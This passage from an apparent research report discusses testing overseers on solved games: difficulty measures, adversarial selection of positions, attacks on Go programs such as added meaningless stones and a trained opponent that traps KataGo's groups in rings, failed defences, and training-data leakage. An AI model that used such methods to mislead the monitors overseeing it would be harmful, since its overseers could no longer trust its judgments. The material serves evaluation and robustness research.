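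More search didn't always help at first. In one endgame with a pawn on each side, the network alone preferred the winning pawn move. With up to 1,600 simulations, the program switched to a king move that only drew, and it returned to the pawn move for good after about 2,700. In another position, the network and the search both chose a drawing move until the search reached about 12,000 simulations. A measure based on search should therefore require the program to keep choosing the right move as the search grows, not just to find it once.

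A position can be a short distance from mate and still be hard for some engines. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Leela and another engine in which White could force mate in five moves. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding the mate, because its network had directed the search elsewhere. A conventional chess program would typically find it almost at once, because it checks short lines more systematically.

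### A game with a short formula

Nim, the main subject of Zhou and Riis's study, shows more clearly how difficulty depends on the method. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing each heap size in binary and adding up each column gives the game value. The player to move loses if every column total is even and wins otherwise.

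| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **2** | **1** | **5** |

Three column totals are odd, so the player to move can win, but only by making every total even. Only the heap of nine can change the eights column, and reducing it to two makes every total even. Taking seven counters from that heap is therefore the only winning move out of 23, which gives a blunder potential of 0.96. Someone who knows the formula can work this out on paper in a minute.

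Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this five-heap game. In the position above, its network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, a losing move. The search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

The program's value network was less accurate on bigger boards. It predicted the right winner in 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, about one seven-millionth as many as Connect Four.

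Two further experiments suggest that the formula causes much of the difficulty. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the tables identified the best move about twice as often as the network had. In the other, they kept the network and the board but let each player take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. In the original game, the network must learn to tell whether totals are odd or even, which is often hard for neural networks because changing a single counter can reverse the answer.

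The evidence is weaker for value questions, because the table was about as good as the network at naming the winner on five heaps. Zhou and Riis also used only one type of network and acknowledge that others might suit the game better.

A row of 100 heaps with one counter each shows how much the measures can differ. All the moves are equivalent, so the blunder potential is 0. The game lasts 100 plies, so by distance it is extremely deep. The player to move loses whenever the number of single-counter heaps is even, and an overseer who knows this rule can answer immediately, whether there are 100 heaps or 1,000. A network that has to learn the rule from examples may do no better than chance.

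The measures therefore carry over best between overseers who reach their answers in similar ways. Among human chess players, blunder potential predicted errors for beginners and masters alike. Decision depth is more informative about programs that search than about a network that answers without searching. A language model could resemble any of these. If it applies the formula correctly, Nim is trivial, but if it judges the heaps by their resemblance to earlier examples, it may fail as Zhou and Riis's network did.

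### Testing in bands of difficulty

Because no measure fits every overseer, it is better to divide positions into bands of difficulty and report accuracy in each than to pick the hardest positions and report one score. Readers can then see where the overseer stops being reliable, and can recalculate the average for a different mix of difficulties. With 300 positions in each of five bands, the standard error within a band is at most 2.9 percentage points.

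Bands based on distance from the end of the game should each span several distances and contain equal numbers of wins and losses. The winner makes the last move, so a win for the player to move is always an odd number of plies from the end, and a loss is always an even number. A band containing only positions 19 plies from the end would therefore contain only wins, and an overseer who always answered "win" would score 100%. Draws need separate bands, based on decision depth or blunder potential.

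A tester who bands positions by distance still has to choose where they come from, because positions at the same distance can come from random play or from a master's game. Salant and Spenkuch drew theirs from real games so that the moves would be realistic. Filling the same bands from each source, as Boige and colleagues did for Connect Four, largely rules out distance as the reason for any difference in accuracy between the sources.

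The results also test the measure. If accuracy falls from one band to the next, the measure captures something this overseer finds hard. If accuracy stays at 70% in every band, the overseer's errors have another cause, and adding positions that are harder by the same measure won't reveal it.

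## Positions selected because an overseer gets them wrong

When no measure computed from the game predicts an overseer's errors, an experimenter can look for the errors directly. *Adversarial selection* means choosing positions because a particular overseer or model gets them wrong. Solved games suit it well, because the oracle can mark each answer as soon as the overseer gives it. The procedure has six steps:

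1. Propose positions, for example from random play or an agent's games.
2. Ask the overseer about each one.
3. Compare the answers with the oracle's.
4. Keep the positions that the overseer got wrong.
5. Look for more failures nearby, for example by changing a disc or two or playing one ply further.
6. Ask the overseer again about every position kept, and score only the new answers.

An experimenter who leaves out step 5 is selecting from a fixed pool. This takes little work, and the experimenter also learns the overseer's error rate on the whole pool, since the overseer has answered every question in it. But this method can't find failures on questions outside the pool.

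Another approach is to take a position that the overseer judges correctly and change it while keeping its value. In Connect Four, the experimenter could swap two discs of different colours, check that the board is still legal and look up the new value. If the value is the same but the overseer's answer is now wrong, the swap shows what misled it. Mirroring the board is easier because it never changes the value, so an overseer who gives different answers for a board and its mirror image must be wrong about at least one of them.

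The approach that takes the most compute is to train an opponent to steer play towards positions the overseer gets wrong. The opponent can only make legal moves, so every such position it finds can occur in a game.

Most evidence on the last two approaches comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Nobody has solved Go on the full 19×19 board, and the programs in these studies play the game rather than oversee it. But each program has a value network, whose task is similar to an overseer's.

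### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no difference to who was winning. Without an oracle, they had to rely on an "examiner", the strong open-source program KataGo running 800 search simulations per position. Write $V(s)$ for the examiner's estimate of the probability that the player to move wins, and $v(s)$ for the estimate of the program under test. A changed position $s'$ counted as a failure if

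$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1, \qquad |v(s) - V(s)| \le 0.15, \qquad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.5.$$

The conditions are that the change hardly affected the examiner's estimate, that the program was about right before the change, and that it was badly wrong afterwards. With a solved game, the first condition would be that the game value stays the same. Exact labels also exist for parts of Go. Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles that an exact solver had labelled.

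The table shows the results for four programs' value networks, without search, when the team could add up to two stones.

| Program | Games in which the team found a failure | Average number of evaluations by the program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 6,152 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 37,533 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 11,108 |
| CGI | 100% | 40 |

The 100% for KataGo means that every game yielded at least one failure, with about 600,000 changed positions per game available to try, not that its network was usually wrong. The last column is more informative because it shows that failures were much easier to find for CGI than for the other three. KataGo was by far the strongest player of the four, but its value network was not the hardest to mislead.

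Search reduced KataGo's errors but did not eliminate them. When KataGo ran 50 simulations per position, the team still found a badly wrong value estimate in 11 of 19 games and a losing move choice in 13.

Three amateur players then checked 100 of the failures. In 90% of cases, they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. They could always see that the program's move was wrong when it had chosen without search, but only 70% of the time when it had searched first. A position that a strong program gets wrong may therefore be easy for a person, so someone who wants hard positions for human overseers can't simply reuse a program's failures.

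The network made many of the wrong moves because it relied on the most recent move, which was now one of the added stones. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two orders of the same moves, the one-stone attack on the KataGo network's choice of move succeeded 58% of the time, down from 84%, and the two-stone attack succeeded 89% of the time, down from 100%. Preceding moves also affected how often human chess players blundered, so an experimenter should decide in advance whether overseers will see the preceding moves.

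In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object that these positions are unrealistic because the move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could force such a move would have easier ways to win. The objection matters less for an overseer who sees only the board, but it is a good reason not to treat the positions as typical of play.

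### Training an opponent to find the failures

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. Like any other player, the opponent could only place stones or pass. It learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the opponent improved.

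The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the team added a rule against premature passing, this opponent lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained another. The new one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. Even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, it lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs could still beat this opponent because it was not good at Go in general.

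For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. An overseer who relied on those estimates would have approved KataGo's play almost to the end. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, so the weakness didn't depend on a precise sequence of computer moves.

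Results like this give a lower bound on a player's *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent gains over the value of the game. If $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average result of opponent $\sigma$ against player $\pi$, and $V$ is the game value for $\sigma$'s side,

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - V.$$

Any trained opponent gives a lower bound on the maximum value of $u$, but a failed attempt gives no upper bound, since a better opponent may exist.

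An opponent that has found one winning method will probably keep using it, so its games may contain thousands of examples of the same mistake. *Quality-diversity* search addresses this by looking for good solutions that differ from one another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses this kind of search to find settings in which an agent fails. For Connect Four, an experimenter could group positions by game value, number of discs and the kind of threat on the board, then search for failures in every group.

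### Defences that worked until someone attacked again

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which its developers had already tried, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The second was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. The third was to train a program with a *transformer*, a network design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's.

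| Defence | Against opponents from before the defence | Against an opponent retrained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Never lost | Lost 65% at 4,096 simulations |
| More practice (KataGo, May 2024) | – | Lost 56% at 65,536 simulations |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent | Lost 42% at 65,536 simulations |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% at 512 simulations | Lost 78% at 65,536 simulations |

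Most of the new attacks were again based on rings that varied in size, location or the stones inside. People found every variation about equally easy to defend against. One opponent that didn't use a ring beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 simulations, using a method in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the retrained opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations, and 27% when it ran 65,536. Another opponent, trained against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

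Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with conventional ones. They played 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring, against Wang and colleagues' opponent. The mixed network lost 24% of the games, compared with 70% for a conventional network. It also predicted more accurately which stones in the rings would survive. However, Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the opponent against the new network, and earlier defences failed when the opponent was retrained against them.

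KataGo officially added support for transformers on 29 July 2026, with networks stronger than all its previous ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a retrained opponent. In an August live stream, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by playing deliberately bad-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is weak evidence about any particular version.

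Like KataGo, an overseer that trains on its own failures might learn the test positions, or one version of the mistake, and still make the mistake in other forms. A high score on the old set is therefore not enough to show that training fixed the problem. The experimenter has to search again for positions that the retrained overseer gets wrong.

### Why the same overseer can score 0%, 70% or 85%

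Selection also affects the score when an overseer's answers are partly a matter of luck. Suppose an overseer judges a pool of 1,000 positions, with a 10% chance of error on 900 of them and a 60% chance on the other 100. The expected number of errors in one pass is $900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.6 = 150$, so the overseer's expected accuracy is 85%.

If the experimenter scores the overseer's original answers on those 150 positions, the overseer gets 0%, because the positions were chosen for its wrong answers. If the overseer answers again and its new errors are independent of the old ones, it should do better. Of the 150 positions, 90 are easy ones on which it was unlucky, and it should get 81 of these right. It should also get 24 of the 60 hard ones right, for a total of 105 out of 150, or 70%.

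In general, if $r_i$ is the chance of error on position $i$, the expected accuracy on a second attempt at the failures is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

An experimenter who wants mostly hard positions can repeat the selection, keeping only those that the overseer gets wrong every time.

| Positions kept | Expected number | Share that are hard | Accuracy when asked afresh |
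|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 10% | 85% |
| Wrong once | 150 | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong twice | 45 | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong three times | 22.5 | 96% | 42% |

The overseer is the same in every row. With more rounds, its accuracy would approach 40%, its true accuracy on the hard positions.

Repeating the question is useless if the overseer always gives the same answer, as a network without randomness does, because the second score would also be 0%. Rewording the question or reflecting the board can show whether the error depends on the presentation. To learn whether the error extends beyond the selected positions, the experimenter needs new positions with the same features. A human overseer may remember the board, so it is better to wait before asking again or to ask someone else of similar skill. If the overseer has an adviser, the adviser should also answer again from scratch, since one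 unusually persuasive argument may have caused the original error.

### Comparing overseers on one overseer's failures

Suppose a second overseer has the same two error rates, but its 100 hard positions are unrelated to the first overseer's. On the 150 positions that the first overseer got wrong, the second should score 85%, as it would on any sample from the pool. The first scores 70%, even when it answers them afresh. A comparison on this set would therefore put the second overseer 15 points ahead, although the two are equally good.

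Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found similar effects in tests for language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they filtered test sets with 18 different models. The stronger the filtering model, the more the scores of the tested models fell. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

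The filter was a version of AFLite, a method that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to remove examples whose wording gives away the answer. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and tests them on the rest, then removes the examples they usually get right. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), for instance, trains the classifier 20 times and discards examples it gets right more than 80% of the time. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) notes that the method selects from existing examples without altering them.

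A filter like this could remove Connect Four positions that a crude rule can judge, but it can also create a new shortcut. In Tromp's UCI set, for example, removing every position that the rule "always answer win" judges correctly leaves only losses and draws. An overseer who always answers "loss" would then score 72%. The experimenter should balance the game values after filtering as well as before.

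*Dynabench* (2021) presents a platform on which people write new questions while interacting with current models. It argues that tests should change along with the models, because models had begun to exceed human scores on fixed tests soon after the tests were published, yet still failed simple challenge examples. Dynabench therefore collects questions over several rounds, using the best models of the time. This helps people find and fix weaknesses, because the next round can target the next model. However, the scores from any one round don't fairly compare the model that people were trying to fool with other models.

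*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises two further objections. Adding many adversarial examples can give rare events too much weight, and the people writing them may focus on a few properties of one model. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a partial remedy for the second problem, in which Dynabench lets people write examples against an ensemble of models.

In the example with two overseers, the experimenter could take equal numbers of failures from each. Both would then score 77.5% on fresh answers, correctly showing that they are equally good. But a third overseer with the same abilities and unrelated weaknesses would score 85%. If the comparison includes new overseers, it is better to select positions using only models that aren't being tested. The comparison can still be unfair, because an overseer from the same model family as a model used for selection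 will probably share some of that model's mistakes.

If the two overseers' errors are unrelated, they should share only about 22 misses among the 1,000 positions on a first pass. A much larger overlap would suggest either that the overseers have a common weakness or that those positions are hard for everyone. An experimenter could test a third overseer on the shared misses to help tell which.

### Reporting the search

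A set of positions that an overseer gets wrong proves that it makes mistakes and can show what those mistakes have in common, such as a tendency to miss diagonal lines. It doesn't show how often the overseer will be wrong in use, because the number of failures found depends on how long and how well the experimenter searched.

If an overseer answers 1,000 randomly drawn positions without an error, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its error rate on positions drawn this way is below about 0.3%. If a targeted search of 1,000 positions finds no error, the experimenter learns only that this search found none within its budget. That result doesn't bound the error rate, because each choice depends on earlier answers and the positions are no longer a random sample.

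The report of a test should therefore include a baseline and say how many questions the overseer answered, where the search started and what it was allowed to change. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several ways of steering a sequence model towards illegal moves against a baseline adversary that plays random legal moves. An experimenter could likewise ask the overseer the same number of questions about randomly selected positions. If random selection finds failures just as quickly, the overseer's errors are common and the search has added little.

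For human overseers, the main obstacle is the number of questions. At one minute per board, the 6,152 evaluations that Lan and colleagues needed on average for KataGo would take a person over 100 hours. An experimenter could search against a model instead and show people only the positions it gets wrong, but those failures may not carry over. When Wang and colleagues tried the opponent that easily beat KataGo against other programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A small trial would show whether a model is a useful substitute. If people misjudge 20% of the positions the model gets wrong and 18% of randomly chosen positions from the same source, selecting against the model has hardly made the test harder for them.

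## Published solutions and opening databases in training data

A test of judgment assumes the overseer has to work out the answers. For Connect Four and chess endgames, many answers are on the internet, and a language model may have been trained on them. *Leakage* means that a model's training data contained test positions, their values or published solutions. Leakage can raise an overseer's score without improving its judgment on the tasks that solved games stand in for, which have no published answers.

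### What is public

Connect Four positions with eight discs are the most likely to appear in training data. Tromp's UCI file of 67,557 such positions has been available since February 1995, and its licence lets anyone copy and adapt it. Each row gives the contents of the 42 squares as x, o or b (blank), followed by "win", "loss" or "draw", so a model trained on the file gets each position together with its result.

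The complete eight-ply database behind that file fits into 12 KB when compressed, and Tromp's website uses it to play perfectly. Böck put the full 89.6 GB table on the research archive Zenodo, along with an opening book that evaluates all 184,275 eight-ply positions. Pascal Pons's solver, which Boige and colleagues used, has its own opening book. Books such as James Allen's *The Complete Book of Connect 4* also describe strategies.

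Chess endgame tables are public, as are large collections of games. Lichess's Masters database has more than 2.7 million games played by strong players since 1952. Such a database records the moves people chose but doesn't show whether those moves preserve the game value, although the popular moves in well-studied openings are usually good.

### Recall, knowledge and outside help

An overseer that has read all this could use it in different ways, such as by remembering that a particular row of the UCI file ends in "loss". That memory is leakage because it doesn't help the overseer judge any position outside the file.

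The overseer might instead have learned a strategy. In Connect Four, for example, the second player can answer every disc by dropping another on top of it. This is always possible because each column has six squares, and it gives the second player every square in the second, fourth and sixth rows. An overseer that uses this strategy to judge a position it has never seen shows knowledge of the game, wherever it learned the strategy.

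In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish what a model has learned about the process that produced its training data from what it retains about individual examples. A model that can do arithmetic may give the right value of $2^{100}$ without having memorised it. In a solved game the rules fix every value, so a correct answer alone can't show whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The experimenter has to compare positions whose values are public with equally hard positions whose values are not. An overseer that relies on its understanding of the game should do about as well on both.

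An overseer with web access or the ability to run code can get answers it hasn't memorized. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of exposure during a test: search results that reveal the name of the benchmark, pages that give context for the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Solved games add a worse problem, because a solver can answer questions that have never appeared anywhere, and a capable model can write a solver itself.

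Checking for memorised answers won't detect whether a model looks them up during the test. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing scientific instruments, therefore uses two checks. In the first, each model tries to write out the reference designs from memory, without tools. The second audits what the model retrieves during the test. Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced one of 16 scored designs from memory but still failed the corresponding task, so even clear recall doesn't always raise a score.

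### How much could a model memorise?

Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. What the models retained levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a different set-up. The table shows how many parameters each file would take up at the high and low estimates.

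| File | Size | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 0.8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-ply database, compressed | 12 KB | 27,000 | 120,000 |
| UCI file, compressed | 394 KB | 0.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Full Connect Four table | 89.6 GB | 200 billion | 900 billion |
| Lichess's partial eight-piece chess table | 63 TiB | 150 trillion | 690 trillion |

Even at the low estimate, a model with eight billion parameters could store the UCI file 2,000 times over. The full Connect Four table would use all the capacity of a very large model. The table is also a binary file of decision diagrams, which a developer would be unlikely to include in training text.

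Even a model with room for a file can memorise it only by training on it, perhaps more than once. But a single copy can have some effect. *Hubble* (2025) describes language models trained with known test questions deliberately mixed into their data. On three question sets, accuracy rose on questions that had appeared only once in 100 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

A model could therefore plausibly have memorised only the early positions one by one. Böck counts 261,234 positions with eight discs or fewer, about one in 17 million of the total. There are 12 million positions with exactly twelve discs and 395 million with sixteen. The values of these later positions are available in the full table or from a solver, but not in a short public list like the UCI file.

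### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models have memorised Connect Four values. The closest evidence comes from chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared models on three sets of 500 positions:

- *Well-known openings.* Each position occurs at least 1,000 times in Lichess's Masters database.
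- *Random moves.* Each side has made ten random legal moves from the start, and the resulting position is not in the database.
- *Random pieces.* Both kings and up to ten other pieces per side stand on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish measured how much each move worsened the position in hundredths of a pawn (*centipawns*), capped at 1,000. An illegal move also counted as a loss of 1,000. GPT-5 ran with both minimal and moderate reasoning, and the Gemini and Claude models used their lowest reasoning settings. The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero with two seconds per position.

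| Model | Average loss: openings | Random moves | Random pieces | Illegal moves: openings | Random moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 584 | 852 | 987 | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 552 | 898 | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 11.7 | 72 | 298.8 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 | 0.2% | 8% | 52% |
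| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 | 2% | 17% | 72% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 3.9 | 17.7 | 53.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Some of the losses for GPT and Leela are calculated from the study's averages and percentage changes. The illegal-move rates for GPT come from a second scoring of the same answers, using a different notation for the moves.)

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move rose from 11.7 on well-known openings to 298.8 on random pieces, about the value of a knight or bishop. Without substantial reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves on random pieces were no better than moves drawn at random.

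However, the unfamiliar positions may also have been harder. Leela never trained on human games, yet its loss rose about 14-fold between the first and last sets, compared with about 25-fold for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. If Leela's increase came from difficulty alone, difficulty could explain much of GPT-5's increase too. But Leela learned from its own games, where the pieces rarely look randomly scattered, so unfamiliarity probably contributed to its increase as well, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

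Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules are easier to break when the king is in check, since most moves are then illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random-piece positions and only 0.4% of the openings. In the random-piece positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% otherwise, so nearly all its illegal moves came from missing or mishandling a check. The weaker models made illegal moves more often in random-piece positions than in positions reached by random moves, even when they were not in check. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 33% to 52%.

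Claude's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and on random pieces it hit that limit 40% of the time. Excluding those answers reduces its illegal-move rate from 72% to 54%.

The labels are also less certain than in a solved game, because they are an engine's estimates. In one position from the Ruy Lopez opening, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning recommended a standard reply that strong players have used for generations. Stockfish preferred another move and scored the standard reply as a loss of 13 centipawns. An average loss of 11.7 centipawns on openings may therefore include many sound moves. This uncertainty hardly matters for a difference of nearly 300 centipawns, but it would matter when comparing two models that both play openings well.

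Newer models are much stronger at chess. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lichess's scale, using high reasoning settings and 32 games per model. A typical FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster, is rated 2470. On 1,000 positions from human games, the two models avoided a serious mistake 87% and 89% of the time. They could hardly play this well if they often made illegal moves. But the study didn't separate familiar positions from unfamiliar ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on these models or their successors.

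### Models trained on published puzzles

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three very small language models, called KinGPT, on chess positions paired with their best moves. Each model has 25 million parameters and can only suggest chess moves. One trained on 13.3 million positions from Lichess's public puzzle database, one on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish, and one on both.

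Tang tested them on 300 puzzles in which the player to move can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. These puzzles contain 600 positions to solve. ChessGPT, a model with three billion parameters, had trained on chess games, puzzles and websites.

| Model | Training data | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT | Puzzles | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT | Engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
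| KinGPT | Both | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT (base version) | Chess text and games | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| RedPajama, on which ChessGPT is based | General text | 1.2% | 19.3% |

KinGPT also scored higher than C1-4B, a chess-trained model with four billion parameters, on a broader range of puzzles (70.3% against 53.6%), although the two models were tested on different samples. Tang concludes that high puzzle scores can come from pattern matching and don't show that a model understands chess.

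Tang removed every test position from the puzzle training data, so the puzzle-trained model had learned something that works on new puzzles rather than simply recalling answers. It is unknown whether this would also work in ordinary games, because all the tests used puzzles. The model trained on games did far worse, but it also had about 1/240 as many positions and a twentieth as much training, so the type of position may not be the main reason.

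There is evidence that a network trained on chess can learn rules that carry over to strange positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model and tested it on positions very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unusual puzzles. It was weaker at a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, where programs that search ahead did better.

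In Tang's study, RedPajama found the best move in 2.0% of positions when it had ten attempts, and in 21.2% when an engine checked each attempt and explained why it was wrong. An overseer that can query a solver even indirectly, for example by learning whether its last answer was right, may gain in the same way.

### Looking for leakage

When the training data is public, an experimenter can search it. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 TB of web text, which lets users find exact matches within seconds. They split each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and measured the share that occur in the text. They labeled a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80% and "clean" if it was less than 20%. Half of the 24 widely used benchmarks they tested had a noticeable overlap with the text.

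This method suits prose better than game boards. In a row of the UCI file, 50 characters cover only 25 of the 42 squares, and most of those are blank, so different positions can share the same string. The search would also miss a position written as a list of moves, a drawing or a row of digits, or stored in a compressed database. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) found the same difficulty with ordinary tables, where identical records reappear under different column names. Most developers of leading models also don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it.

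An experimenter can test whether a closed model has trained on a dataset by asking questions it should be able to answer only if it had seen the data. An early paper, *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt and Nori, 2024), found that language models had trained on many popular tables. Gorla and Puduppully describe later work which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised two classic UCI datasets, Iris and Wine, word for word.

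*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) uses easier, multiple-choice questions. The model must choose among five ways to fill in hidden values in a row, or pick the genuine row from five complete ones. The paper repeats the questions with altered versions of the table to see what the model relies on. These tests found signs of exposure to four of eight public datasets, including the Adult census dataset, from which earlier tests had failed to extract a single complete row. The eight datasets did not include Connect Four.

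The second kind of question wouldn't work on the UCI file, which UCI describes as containing every legal eight-ply position of its type, because an overseer could identify a genuine row from the rules alone. It would be better to ask the overseer to value the same position twice, once in the file's format and once as a drawing. Higher accuracy in the file's format would suggest that it had memorized the file's values, though it might just find that format easier to read. As Silvestri and colleagues stress, a test like this can reveal exposure but can't rule it out.

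Developers have another option because they control the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes deliberately adding some test questions to it. Because the developer knows which questions were added, it can see what memorised answers look like for that model and use this to correct the model's score on other questions. For a solved game, adding a few thousand labelled positions would take little effort, but an outside experimenter can't do this to a finished model.

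### Making memorised answers useless

Reflecting the board left to right is the easiest change, but the UCI file should already contain both versions of each position, so the reflected position may be another row in the file. A model that can use the symmetry could also undo the reflection and reproduce the memorized answer.

Replacing the symbols or renaming the columns changes the text more. In *Hubble*, planting questions in the training data in a multiple-choice format didn't help models when the same questions appeared as sentences to complete, so a change of format can block recall. Relabeling may also make the board harder to read, but perhaps not by much. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) replaced the players' usual symbols with random letters in pictures of four games, including Connect Four, and the average accuracy of 14 models changed by less than three percentage points.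 A model that reasons at length can still translate the board back into its familiar form.

Changing a game's rules makes its published values wrong. Alam gave models finished boards and asked who had won, either under the normal rules or reversed ones, where four in a row loses. On the same boards, accuracy averaged 67.1% with the normal rules and 52.5% with the reversed ones. Replacing "winner" and "loser" with made-up words raised accuracy under the reversed rules to 63.1%. None of these questions required looking ahead or remembering a published value. A lower score under new rules may therefore show only that the model keeps applying the old ones, which is a weakness in an overseer but isn't leakage.

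An unusual board size avoids that confusion because the rules stay the same. The experimenter can solve a smaller board and keep the values private. Böck's program solved the board with six columns and six rows, which has 69 billion positions, in a little over two hours using 32 GB of memory. The result from the starting position is public for many sizes, so the test should use later positions.

Knowledge of standard Connect Four may not carry over to a board of a different size. Tromp's results show that the first player wins on the standard board, the second player wins if the board has one more column, and perfect play leads to a draw if it has one more row. The strategy of playing on top of the opponent's last disc works only when columns have an even number of squares. An overseer who understands the standard game, and has not memorised anything, could therefore do badly on a board with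 five or seven rows. Testing people who know the standard game, or a network trained without the published values, would show how much harder the new board is.

On the standard board, the experimenter can avoid the eight-ply lists by choosing positions with more discs. Nine discs are not enough, because if an eight-disc position is lost for the player to move, every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. A model that has memorized the eight-disc value can therefore deduce the value of each nine-disc position that follows. Of the 182,383 unfinished eight-disc positions, 43,083 are lost for the player to move. Starting at twelve discs or more leaves a safer margin, but a test without openings doesn't measure how well an overseer judges them.

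Keeping the test set secret prevents a model from memorising its answers, but not from training on very similar questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in a benchmark and tested them on the other half. On a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It rose by 10 to 11 points when reworded questions made up four in every 10,000 training examples, about the rate the team had found in real training data. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of such rewordings.

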